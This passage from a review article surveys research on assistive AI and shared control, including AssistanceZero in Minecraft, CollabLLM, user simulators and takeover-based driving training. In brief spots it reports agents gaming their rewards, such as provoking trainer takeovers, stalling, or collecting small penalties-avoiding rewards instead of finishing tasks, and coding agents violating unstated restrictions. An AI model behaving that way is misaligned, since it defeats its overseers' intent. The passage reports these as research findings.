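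| Signalling user | 18 | 46 | 31 | 23 |
| Slow user | 0 | 0 | 31 | 23 |
| Erratic user | 10 | 10 | 38 | 21 |

The slow user did about equally well with all four assistants, landing in 29% to 38% of attempts. With 100 attempts for each assistant, chance could explain the differences. Reddy and colleagues conclude that designers may be able to save people's time by first training the assistant without them. But the erratic user landed in only 4% of attempts with the assistant that had practised alone, compared with 21% to 23% with the others. This user had landed in 15% of attempts unaided in a separate test, so the assistant may even have made its performance worse.

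Practising with the slow user did not help an assistant work with the signalling user, because the slow user's commands were attempts to fly, whereas the signalling user only indicated the direction of the landing site. A training partner therefore has to express its goal in roughly the way the real user will.

Fine-tuning should help with this, but the 2018 studies didn't measure how much. Everyone who flew with an assistant used one that had been through both stages, and the studies didn't compare it with one that had only trained alone.

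### Practising with an imitation

Another way to save people's time is to train the assistant with a copy of itself. This method, called *self-play*, has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) why it works less well when the players are on the same side. In a competitive game, an agent that plans for a strong opponent gains when a human opponent makes a mistake. In one of their examples, it expects 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, an agent that expects a perfect partner chooses a plan worth 8 points if both play well, but they get only 1 when the human makes a mistake.

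Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people. They used half of the recordings to train a neural network to imitate a player by predicting the player's next action, a method called *behaviour cloning*. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this imitation as its partner, and used the other half of the recordings to train a second imitation for testing.

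Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the second imitation. The agent trained with an imitated partner did better with the second imitation and, by a smaller margin, with real people in most kitchens, even though its training partner was crude. That partner sometimes walked into the other player over and over, so the researchers added a rule that made it take a random action when it got stuck. It also predicted the real participants' actions much less accurately than it predicted the second imitation's.

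A planner that chose its moves using the same imitation did worse. It did well with an exact model of its partner, but with the imitation it could do very badly because the two players got stuck. Reinforcement learning seems to tolerate errors in a user model that a planner can't.

Designers may not need recordings of people. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) describes agents that practised with a varied population of artificial partners, including some that played badly. In Overcooked, these agents scored higher than agents trained with an imitation of a person, even when the test partner was such an imitation. But both players in Overcooked know that the aim is to serve soup. An assistant that doesn't know its user's goal needs to practise with partners who vary in what they want as well as in how skilled they are.

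### A stand-in built from five minutes of data

For a physical robot, the simulation has to reproduce the machine as well as the user. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates both for assembly tasks in which parts fit together with less than a millimetre to spare. Users moved a small hand-held arm, and a larger robot arm copied the motion to mesh gears, tighten a nut or insert a peg. The assistant added a small correction to each command, as Schaff and Walter's did.

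For each task, Sha and colleagues recorded less than five minutes of a person operating the robot. They used the recordings to build the user model and to tune the simulator's control settings, its friction and the position of each object's centre of mass until the simulated movements matched the real ones. They wanted a user model that needed little data, since anyone with a large set of good recordings could train a robot to do the whole job alone. The model also had to behave sensibly when the assistant moved the arm somewhere the person had never taken it.

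Their user model is a lookup table. It measures how far the arm's current command is from each recorded one,

$$d = w_1\lVert p-p'\rVert + w_2\,\text{angle}(q,q') + w_3\lvert u-u'\rvert$$

where $p$ is the position of the gripper, $q$ its orientation and $u$ how far open it is, and the weights $w$ set how much each counts. It picks one of the nearest commands at random, favouring closer ones, and replays between 5 and 15 recorded commands from that point. Random disturbances add some variety. A neural network has to extrapolate when it meets an unfamiliar situation, but apart from the disturbances, the lookup returns only commands that a person actually gave.

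The assistant then trained entirely in simulation. Its reward included a bonus for finishing the task, a penalty for dropping the part, and smaller penalties for pressing too hard or making large corrections. Sha and colleagues varied the control settings and added errors to the positions of the parts so the assistant wouldn't depend on the simulation being exact.

They compared it with an assistant trained the same way, but alongside a neural network that imitated the same recordings. The table shows progress in tightening the nut with five simulated users, where 1 is a finished job and 0 is no useful progress.

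| Training partner | Slow expert | Erratic expert | Expert | Neural-network imitation | Lookup model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Neural-network imitation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Lookup model | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.81 |

The assistant trained with the neural network was worse than no assistant, even for the user it had trained with. Sha and colleagues think this assistant rarely finished successfully during practice, so it learned to collect the smaller rewards instead. The assistant trained with the lookup model helped all five users with the nut, but it lowered the expert's score on the peg from 0.99 to 0.93. The test somewhat favours the lookup model, because the researchers built the three expert users by imitating successful runs of their own system.

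Sixteen people then used the real robot, with no further training for the assistant. Twelve were beginners, who meshed gears or inserted pegs, and four were experienced operators, who tightened nuts. With the assistant, they succeeded more often in all three tasks, by up to 30% in the nut task, and generally finished faster. They also found the work less demanding. In the gear task, beginners did better with this assistant than with the one trained on the neural network.

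The nut result comes from 20 attempts with each method. All the participants were male students. They knew when the assistant was on and what it was supposed to do, which may have influenced their ratings. Sha and colleagues also note that the recordings show people operating the robot unaided, and that people may behave differently once they have help.

### Helping to build an unknown house

The users in these experiments had one task or a few possible targets. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiment has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20. Its simplified world has 11 by 10 by 10 spaces, each holding one of ten block types (including air). The goal is a house, which the user sees as a transparent blueprint. The assistant can't see the blueprint, and the two can't talk.

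Both players can move, place blocks and break them. They share a score, which rises by one for each correct change to the building and falls by one for each incorrect change. Some help requires little knowledge of the goal. For example, if the user marks out the edge of a foundation, the assistant can dig out the middle. Helping with decorations requires much more knowledge, since the assistant has to know which block goes where.

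The researchers first replaced the user with a fixed model that imitates human players, which turns the game into a single-agent problem with a hidden goal. They then trained an assistant with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method that tries actions and makes those that turn out better than expected more likely. PPO could easily build a house when it could see the blueprint, but it learned to do almost nothing when it couldn't. The simulated user placed or broke 200 blocks when building alone and 203 with the PPO assistant, which contributed 0.0% of the house.

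Laidlaw and colleagues think that PPO failed because it had to learn both what the user wanted and how to help from a very noisy score. The score is noisy because it includes points that the user earned, and because a sensible guess about a block can still be wrong. Suppose that early in training a placement is right 30% of the time. It scores $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ points on average, while standing still scores 0. The assistant learns to stop placing blocks, so it never gets the practice that would make its guesses right more than half the time.

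They tried 21 variants. In the best one, they rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which could teach it to get in the user's way, and added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. That assistant built 7.2% of the house. In the worst variant, the assistant undid so much of the user's work that its contribution was −14.4%.

### Predicting the goal and searching ahead

Their own method, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from learning to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. In chess, the rules tell the program what each move leads to. In the building game, the next state depends on what the user does and the score depends on the hidden blueprint, so the network has to predict both. It reads the history of the game so far and produces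 four outputs:

1. a probability for each action the assistant could take
2. an estimate of the points still to come
3. for each space in the world, a probability for each type of block in the finished house
4. a probability for each action the user might take next

The third output makes so many goals manageable because the network only has to produce ten probabilities for each of 1,100 spaces, or 11,000 numbers, rather than one for every possible house.

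To choose an action, the program simulates many short futures and builds them into a tree. At each point $h$ in the tree, it tries the assistant action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(h)}}{1+N(h,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average result of that action so far, $\pi$ is its probability from the first output, $N(h,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N(h)$ is the total for all actions. The second term favours actions to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried, and $c$ sets the strength of this preference. The program then draws a user action from the fourth output and works out the new state. When it reaches a point it hasn't visited before, it uses the second output to estimate the rest of the score and updates the averages along the path.

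The search scores each simulated change by averaging over the predicted goals. If the network gives an 80% chance that a space should hold oak, placing oak there is worth $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ points. At 40% it is worth −0.2, so waiting is better. The network predicts the goal again after each simulated user action, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn by waiting. Hindsight optimisation, which Javdani and colleagues used for the feeding robot, does not account for this learning.

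During training, the first output learns to match the actions the search favored, and the second learns to match the points the players later scored. The other two learn from the true blueprint and the user's actual actions, which the simulator can supply afterwards. The network therefore has a correct answer to learn from for every block, whereas PPO had only the score.

With the same simulated user, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the user had to place or break from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the search was switched off after training and the network chose actions directly, so the search helped by giving the network better examples to learn from.

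### Why the best predictor was not the best stand-in

An assistant that succeeds with a simulated user may still fail with a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight user models. Two were trained by reinforcement learning to build the house as well as possible. Three used behaviour cloning on recordings of five people playing 18 games in total, half of the games alone and half with an experienced player assisting. The other three used piKL, which combines imitation with search. It runs a search like the one above but takes $\pi$ from the imitation model, so it favours actions that a person would probably take and, among those, the ones that advance the building.

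The table compares one or two models of each kind with the people. The *prediction error* is the cross entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to what people did. With natural logarithms, an error of 1.89 means a model typically gave the person's action a probability of about 15%, and an error of 6.85 means about 0.1%.

| User model | Prediction error (people alone) | House built after 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
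|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, all 18 games | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search, all 18 games | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-only models built far too fast and predicted people badly. The pure imitation model predicted people best, but after ten minutes it had built only about half as much as people had. Prediction error measures accuracy one action at a time, in situations real people got into, but a stand-in has to play the whole game, including situations created by its own mistakes. Even if it makes a mistake only once in 100 actions, it has a 13% chance of getting through 200 actions without one. After a mistake, it is in a position that few of the recordings cover, so it becomes more likely to make another.

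The search corrects some of these mistakes because it uses the goal, but it makes predictions slightly worse. The setting $c$ controls this tradeoff. At 50, the model stayed closer to the imitation and predicted people better, but it built only 36% of the house in five minutes. At 10, it built 60%, faster than people do. Laidlaw and colleagues chose 30.

They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. The combined models produced the best assistants overall and the reward-only models the worst. However, the combined model unrealistically plans as if the assistant will do nothing. A person who saw the assistant starting on the roof might leave the roof to it.

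Other researchers have found prediction error to be a poor guide. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) reports that models with exactly the same error can behave in radically different ways. It suggests checking whether a model earns about as much reward as people do, but notes that a model could pass by memorising the recordings.

Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, built eight models of motorway drivers and six of people handing over an object. They trained a robot policy with each model, then tested every policy with models built from separate recordings. None of the usual measures of realism reliably identified the best model to train with. One standard measure, the Fréchet distance, ranked the worst handover model first in all 14 versions of the calculation that used it.

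One of the most useful driver models on the motorway crashed in 63% of its own simulated runs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult partners may teach a policy to cope with more. But drivers that accelerated and steered at random, and crashed more than 90% of the time, were poor partners, so the difficulty needs some structure. Training a policy with the same model it would later face wasn't always best either. When the other cars followed one of the driver models, policies trained with five of the other models beat the policy trained with that one.

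These results come from simulation, and the robots didn't have to work out anyone's private goal. Training with reckless drivers might help a self-driving car, but a user model whose actions have little to do with its goal would teach an assistant to ignore the user. For now, the surest way to choose a user model is to train an assistant with it and test the assistant on people.

### Comparison with imitation-based assistants

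Laidlaw and colleagues did this with the combined model. They also built two competing assistants using methods from language-model training. For the *pretrained* assistant, they had the imitation model build 10,000 houses, removed the blueprints, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. This assistant acts when it predicts the user's next action with high confidence, much like a code-completion tool. To make the second assistant, they fine-tuned this network on recordings of the experienced player assisting people, much as developers train chatbots on replies written by people.

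| Assistant | Blocks the simulated user placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated user about 65 actions, while the other two assistants saved four or five. The fine-tuned assistant had little training data because only nine of the recorded games included a human assistant. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings to improve it, but more recordings might have helped more than tuning did.

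"AssistanceZero: Scalably Solving Assistance Games" doesn't compare its method with full RLHF, so the experiment doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF. The paper gives several reasons for this omission. RLHF usually treats the problem as having one agent, and this game has two. In language models, raters compare alternative replies to the same conversation, and the equivalent here would be to compare single actions. But more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a rater can hardly tell whether stepping left was more helpful than stepping up. The paper also notes that fine-tuning alone often brings language models close to the results of RLHF.

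RLHF may still work even though single actions are hard to rate. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips, and a rater who could see the blueprint might judge a longer stretch of building. Nobody has tried this in the building game. Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to apply their method to chat assistants, with a language model playing the user.

The last test used 16 real people. Each person built the same house five times. The first was for practice. In the other four, whose order varied, they built alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. They weren't told anything about the assistants. On a five-point scale, they rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

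Participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. The assistant had learned this behaviour during training, without anyone programming it. Breaking a block is an ordinary action in the game, but the assistant used it as evidence about the blueprint and updated its prediction of the whole wall.

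## Language-model assistants: scoring a reply or a whole collaboration

The Minecraft assistant practised on whole games with a simulated user whose goal it couldn't see, so it learned to treat corrections as clues to that goal. Standard preference training, or RLHF, gives a chatbot no such practice, because raters compare single replies to the same conversation. A clarifying question is useful because of the user's answer and the better work it might lead to, but raters compare replies before seeing either. They can still choose the question, but they have to imagine what would follow.

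### A guess that wins now and loses later

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that reads dates such as 03/04 from a file. Of the people who make this request, 70% put the month first and 30% put the day first. The assistant can write a month-first function straight away or ask which order the file uses. A rater who sees only the request and one reply might give the finished function 8 out of 10 and the question 5, and training on such ratings teaches the assistant to guess instead of asking.

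Now score the whole conversation, with 10 points for a working program and one point off for each message the user writes after the first request. If the assistant asks, the user writes one short answer and the score is 9. A correct guess scores 10. After a wrong guess, the user notices the error three turns later and needs five messages to put everything right, which leaves 5. Guessing therefore averages

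$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 5 = 8.5$$

and asking is better by half a point. With these costs, asking pays only if the guess would be wrong more than 20% of the time. If 90% of users put the month first, guessing averages 9.5 and the question mostly wastes people's time.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar reversal in a simulated coding session. The user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One model wrote the function immediately, but also made it convert the text to lower case and drop common words. The user objected, and the final version was still wrong. Another model asked about the details first, and its final code passed every test. When a language model judged the two opening replies for helpfulness, the immediate code scored higher than the question. Both replies scored zero for correctness, since the code was wrong and the question contained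 no code. The question scored clearly higher only when the score included the next few turns.

### Scoring conversations that haven't happened yet

CollabLLM turns that kind of score into a training method:

1. The software picks a goal, such as a finished article or a programming problem with tests, and hides it from the assistant.
2. A second language model receives the goal and plays the user.
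3. The assistant replies to the conversation so far, perhaps with a draft or a question.
4. The two models continue the conversation for a few turns, and the software samples several such continuations.
5. It scores each continued conversation against the goal and averages the scores.
6. Training makes replies with high averages more likely.

If $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the assistant's reply, $f$ a simulated continuation and $g$ the hidden goal, the reply's reward is

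$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_f\left[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\right]$$

The score $R^*$ is task success plus a rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. In the date example, the question would get the 9 points of the conversation it leads to instead of the 5 it gets on its own. Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues look only a few turns ahead. They found two turns a good compromise.

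They trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. The table compares one of their four trained versions with the original model, both with and without a prompt to ask questions. BLEU measures how much of a document's wording matches the target.

| Assistant | Documents (BLEU) | Code passing tests | Correct maths answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
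| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained on whole conversations | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline figure, an 18.5% gain in task performance, is the average relative improvement over the prompted model across these columns. In coding, the absolute gain was two percentage points.

Those results come from simulation. Wu and colleagues then had 201 people each write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. It reduced time by 15.6% compared with the prompted model, which one participant said "asked me the same questions over and over". No one tested the coding or maths assistants on people.

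The training also made the model ask some needless questions. On a separate set of ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

One reason may be that a score for a whole conversation doesn't show which question helped. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a reward for each question. A fixed language model estimates the probability of the right answer with and without the user's reply to that question, and the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. If the reply raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the reward is $\log 4$, about 1.39. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the reward is zero. The method needs a known right answer during training, which an open-ended request may not have.

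### Is a role-played user good enough?

A language model playing a user tends to be cooperative and clear, whereas real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much this difference matters. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same judges and algorithm, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play the part. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what real people wrote in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with OpenAI's chatbots.

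They then recruited 283 people for writing tasks of at least five turns. At each turn, participants saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked the better one. The assistant trained with the role-played user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained one and 57.3% against the one trained with role-play.

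The assistant trained with role-play had mainly learned to work with its training partner. With that partner, the judges' score for it rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the fine-tuned simulator it scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. Using a larger model for role-play brought no significant gain, but fine-tuning a larger simulator did.

CollabLLM also used a role-played user, and people still preferred the result. The two projects trained different models with different rewards, and they asked people to judge different things. CollabLLM's participants rated the finished document and the whole interaction. Suh's participants chose between single replies, so they could have undervalued a question whose benefit comes later. The 50.6% therefore doesn't refute CollabLLM's study of writers, but it does weaken CollabLLM's simulated results, because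 the same kind of role-played user appeared in both training and testing.

Role-play can teach a narrower skill that carries over to people. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) took detailed descriptions of photographs and removed up to 15 details from each. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked, and the assistant was rewarded for the share of missing details it recovered. When the assistant could ask one question per missing detail, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it could ask nothing, it recovered about 14% with or without training, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than from better guessing.

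Seventy-six people then tried to reproduce photographs with an image generator after an assistant questioned them. The trained assistant brought the images closer to the originals than the untrained one. With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, although they read and wrote more words. Both assistants kept asking until the person chose to stop, so this experiment tests which questions to ask, not whether to ask them. In simulation, when the trained assistant could decide when to stop, it stopped too early, and the share of details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower.

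### Giving the simulator opinions and hidden thoughts

A real user often notices a fault without mentioning it. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), Naous, Boutilier and colleagues train a simulator to write a private evaluation before each message, with its thoughts and a rating from 1 to 5. The assistant's reward can then come from these ratings, without a separate judge. The WildChat conversations don't record what users were thinking, so the researchers had another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, infer it.

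The researchers compared the simulators' ratings with people's own scores for 909 conversations. The correlation was 0.38 to 0.40, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Models of the same sizes that were only prompted to play users reached 0.24 to 0.34. Using the simulators' ratings as the reward cut the computation for training by more than half. The assistant trained this way satisfied 41.4% of the items on checklists written for real users' requests, compared with 41.1% for one trained with a separate judge and 28.8% before training. A language model did this grading, and nobody tried the assistants in conversation.

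Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, use hidden thoughts differently, to write replies for an assistant to learn from. Their simulator records the imaginary user's beliefs, goals and mood and updates the record at every turn. A teacher model, the Oracle, reads this record and writes well-informed replies. The assistant then learns to imitate those replies while seeing only the conversation. This training improved every reported measure of personalisation on three models. For example, one model's success at following a user's stated or implied preferences rose from 23.4% to 56.8%. On two tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and actions, two of the models improved and the third got worse by 8.2 and 7.0 points. All these results come from benchmarks. People checked a sample of the training conversations but didn't use the assistants.

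Imitating a teacher who knows the answer has a further drawback. An Oracle that knows the date format doesn't need to ask about it, so it would write month-first code in 70% of the training examples and day-first code in 30%. Wang and colleagues show that an assistant trained this way learns the average of the Oracle's replies over all the users who might have written the same messages. In this example, the assistant would never learn to ask. It would guess in the same proportions and be right 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). They list methods for drawing out real users' intentions as future work.

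### The assistance game proposed for chat

Laidlaw and colleagues end their paper on AssistanceZero with a plan for applying assistance games to language models. The actions are the messages, and the state is the conversation so far. A written description of a task somebody might want done replaces the hidden blueprint. A language model plays the user, possibly after fine-tuning on real chats, and another language model checks at the end whether the assistant completed the task. For coding, the goal could be a set of tests.

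They expect such an assistant to ask questions and to have less reason to deceive. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score, since the judge knows what the task was. If the simulated user couldn't see some of the tests, the assistant would also have a reason to look for bugs the user had missed.

Researchers have now tried most of this plan, though not under that name. Suh's training uses a hidden intent, a simulated user based on real chats, and judges given the intent to score the finished conversation. CollabLLM, which came out slightly earlier than the proposal, has a similar structure and includes coding problems with tests. Both use general-purpose training algorithms, without AssistanceZero's separate goal prediction or its search through possible futures. That kind of algorithm failed in Minecraft. It may do better in conversation because a pretrained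 language model can already infer fairly well what people usually mean, but neither project compares the two approaches. Suh's evaluation covers people's preferences and the quality of replies, so it doesn't test the prediction about deception.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies assistance games while the assistant is working, with no extra training, and allows the user's goal to change. Someone shopping for cake ingredients might decide on a vanilla cake for 12 and later add that it can't contain dairy. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals and removes unlikely ones. It then compares the remaining sets in pairs to judge which fits the conversation better, and the assistant acts on sets that win often enough. In tests on shopping, household robotics and coding, this approach matched what users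 wanted better than methods that didn't track goals. However, the conversations were synthetic, and people only helped to check the automatic grading.

### When should an agent come back to the user?

Coding agents can now carry out long development jobs. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main difficulty is shifting from solving tasks to how people communicate with, supervise and trust agents. If the agent can do all the work, a careful instruction at the start might be enough.

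In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle unclear instructions. They wrote full instructions for 48 computer tasks, then removed the goal, the background information or the restrictions, or made them ambiguous. Five models, each running in four agent programs, made 20,160 attempts in total. Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. Unclear background information made agents use far more computation. Unclear restrictions lowered completion by only two points, but the share of runs that obeyed the restrictions fell by 73 points.

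Some of those agents broke rules that nobody had told them about. They could have avoided this by asking, but an agent that doesn't know a rule exists has little reason to ask about it. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions agents did ask could have helped them finish much of the work they left undone, but would not have prevented most of the violations. Nobody answered the questions in the experiment. Instead, for each run in which an agent asked one, the researchers used the same agent's average result when it had full instructions. Their estimate therefore assumes that asking can do no better than full instructions, and the study can't show whether a user who stays involved does better than that.

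Agents also need to choose their questions well. *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long tasks, reports that agents lack a reliable way to ask only when the answer is worth the interruption. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask for details that affect a software task and that the user can provide. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% on incomplete requests while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

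A user's continued input can be more useful than a full instruction at the start when the work changes what they ask for. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, found requests in recorded coding sessions that depended on how the work went, such as on a test failing or on something the agent had told the user. They built a simulated version of each user that makes such requests only when their conditions are met, then replayed 58 sessions with five models. The top-ranked model depended on whether users gave details at the start or made requests as situations came up.

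Sixteen developers read replays of their own sessions with three agents, in which a simulated user typed in their place, and 14 of them changed their ranking of the agents. They didn't work with the agents again themselves. In 52% of replays, the simulated user asked for work that the real developer had never requested. A simpler simulator, given only a list of goals, asked for something too early in 78% of replays, often by stating everything in its first few messages. When a simulated user does that, the agent has full instructions almost from the start, so the replay can't show what collaboration adds.

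A direct test would run the same tasks twice, once with all the requirements stated at the start and once with the user adding requirements along the way. Neither AM-Bench nor SWE-WhatIf makes that comparison. Records of real use offer indirect evidence. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that code written almost entirely by agents introduced security weaknesses at about 3.2 times the rate of code that people and agents wrote together. Developers may delegate different kinds of work than they do jointly with agents, so their involvement may not explain the whole gap.

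Staying involved also affects whether the user can contribute later. In a web-development experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people whose agent wrote the code with people who wrote it themselves with a chatbot's help. The agent group completed the first task more accurately but understood their code much less. When they had to extend it without the agent, they did little better than the chatbot group, even though they started from more accurate code.

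## Shared control during training only

Some people share control with a machine only while it learns. The person, here called the *trainer*, takes over when the learning system, or *agent*, is about to make a mistake, as a driving instructor does with a pupil. The trainer expects to intervene less and less and eventually to leave, after which the trained policy acts alone.

### How a takeover teaches

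Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, taught an agent to drive in a simulator this way. At each step:

1. The agent picks an action $a_n$ for the current state $s$.
2. The trainer, with hands on a steering wheel, decides whether to step in.
3. If the trainer does nothing, the car carries out the agent's action.
4. If the trainer presses a paddle and drives, the car carries out the trainer's action $a_h$ instead.
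5. The software stores the state and the actions. After a takeover, training raises the value of the trainer's action in that state and lowers the value of the agent's.

A takeover is like one of the paired comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected, except that the person demonstrates the better option and may prevent a crash.

The agent never sees a reward from the simulator. Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO) trains its policy $\pi$ to maximise

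$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(\pi) - Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)\right]$$

$Q$ is a stand-in for the usual action value, learned from the takeovers. $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, which encourages the agent to try everything the trainer permits. $Q^{\text{int}}$ is the total cost of the takeovers to expect from here on. Each takeover has a cost, charged only at its first step:

$$C(s,a_n) = 1 - \cos(a_n, a_h)$$

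The penalty is 0 if the agent's and trainer's actions point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The agent receives it for making the trainer override it, whereas Tan and colleagues penalised an assistant for overriding its user.

Without the graded penalty for takeovers, the agent learned to provoke them by driving straight toward the edge of the road, because takeovers led to good driving. It never reached its destination alone. A flat penalty of 1 per takeover also failed, because the agent learned not to move at all. People react late, so the agent may already be correcting its mistake when they take over. The graded penalty is small in that case, while the flat penalty punishes the agent for the correction.

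With the full method, training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps. The trainer drove for about 28% of the steps, or roughly 14 minutes, but had to watch the whole time. The agent then drove alone on unfamiliar roads and reached its destination in 83% of attempts. It drove slowly and gave way a lot at junctions, a habit it picked up from the trainer, because people often slow down to get a car out of trouble.

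### Spreading the lesson to other moments

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use a simpler objective. During a takeover, they label the trainer's action +1 and the agent's rejected action −1, and fit the values to those labels. A second term spreads the values to other steps:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{takeovers}}\left[(Q(s,a_h)-1)^2 + (Q(s,a_n)+1)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{all steps}}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)^2\right]$$

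Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose the agent keeps going straight towards a parked van and the trainer steers left. In that state, left gets a value of +1 and straight gets −1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the second term pulls the value of the action that led to that state towards 0.9, and the value of the action before that towards 0.81. Approaching the van is fine, provided the agent then steers left. Without the second term, success in the driving test fell from 86% to 22%.

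Peng and colleagues tried giving the agent rewards of +1 and −1, and it learned nothing useful. Ordinary value learning requires the state that each action leads to, but the car never carries out the rejected action, so the −1 rewards can't be used. The agent can collect the remaining +1 rewards by driving so badly that the trainer never gives back control.

The table compares results in the same simulator. Success is the share of test journeys the finished agent completed alone. HG-DAgger is an older method that only imitates the trainer.

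| Method and controls | Steps driven by the trainer | All training steps | Crashes in training | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no trainer | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 82% |
| HACO, steering wheel (2022) | 8,316 | 30,000 | 30 | 83% |
| HACO, keyboard (later study) | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 14% |
| HG-DAgger, keyboard | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 4.5% |
| Proxy Value Propagation, keyboard | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 86% |

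HACO's two results differ widely, even though its three inventors also worked on the later study. The controls were different and the 14% comes from a single run, so the outcome may depend heavily on the trainer and the equipment. Proxy Value Propagation also worked in other settings, including the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where an agent learned to drive a route in 16 minutes and the trainer controlled only 1,200 of the 20,000 steps.

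The method assumes that the trainer always demonstrates good actions and pays attention throughout, because it treats a lack of intervention as approval. Knox and Stone's TAMER, by contrast, learned nothing when the trainer gave no feedback.

### Teaching a robot arm

On a physical robot, mistakes can break things and practice takes up somebody's time. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines human takeovers with a reward for finishing the task. It learned to insert memory cards, assemble furniture and fit a timing belt, and succeeded in all 100 test trials of each task. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Policies that only imitated people averaged about 50% success.

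Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, start from a policy that has already learned from 20 demonstrations. They freeze it and train a second network to add a correction to each of its actions:

$$a = a^{\text{base}} + a^{\text{res}}$$

Schaff and Walter's assistant also added a correction to a command, but that command came from the user. Here a machine provides the command, so the robot can keep working after the trainer leaves.

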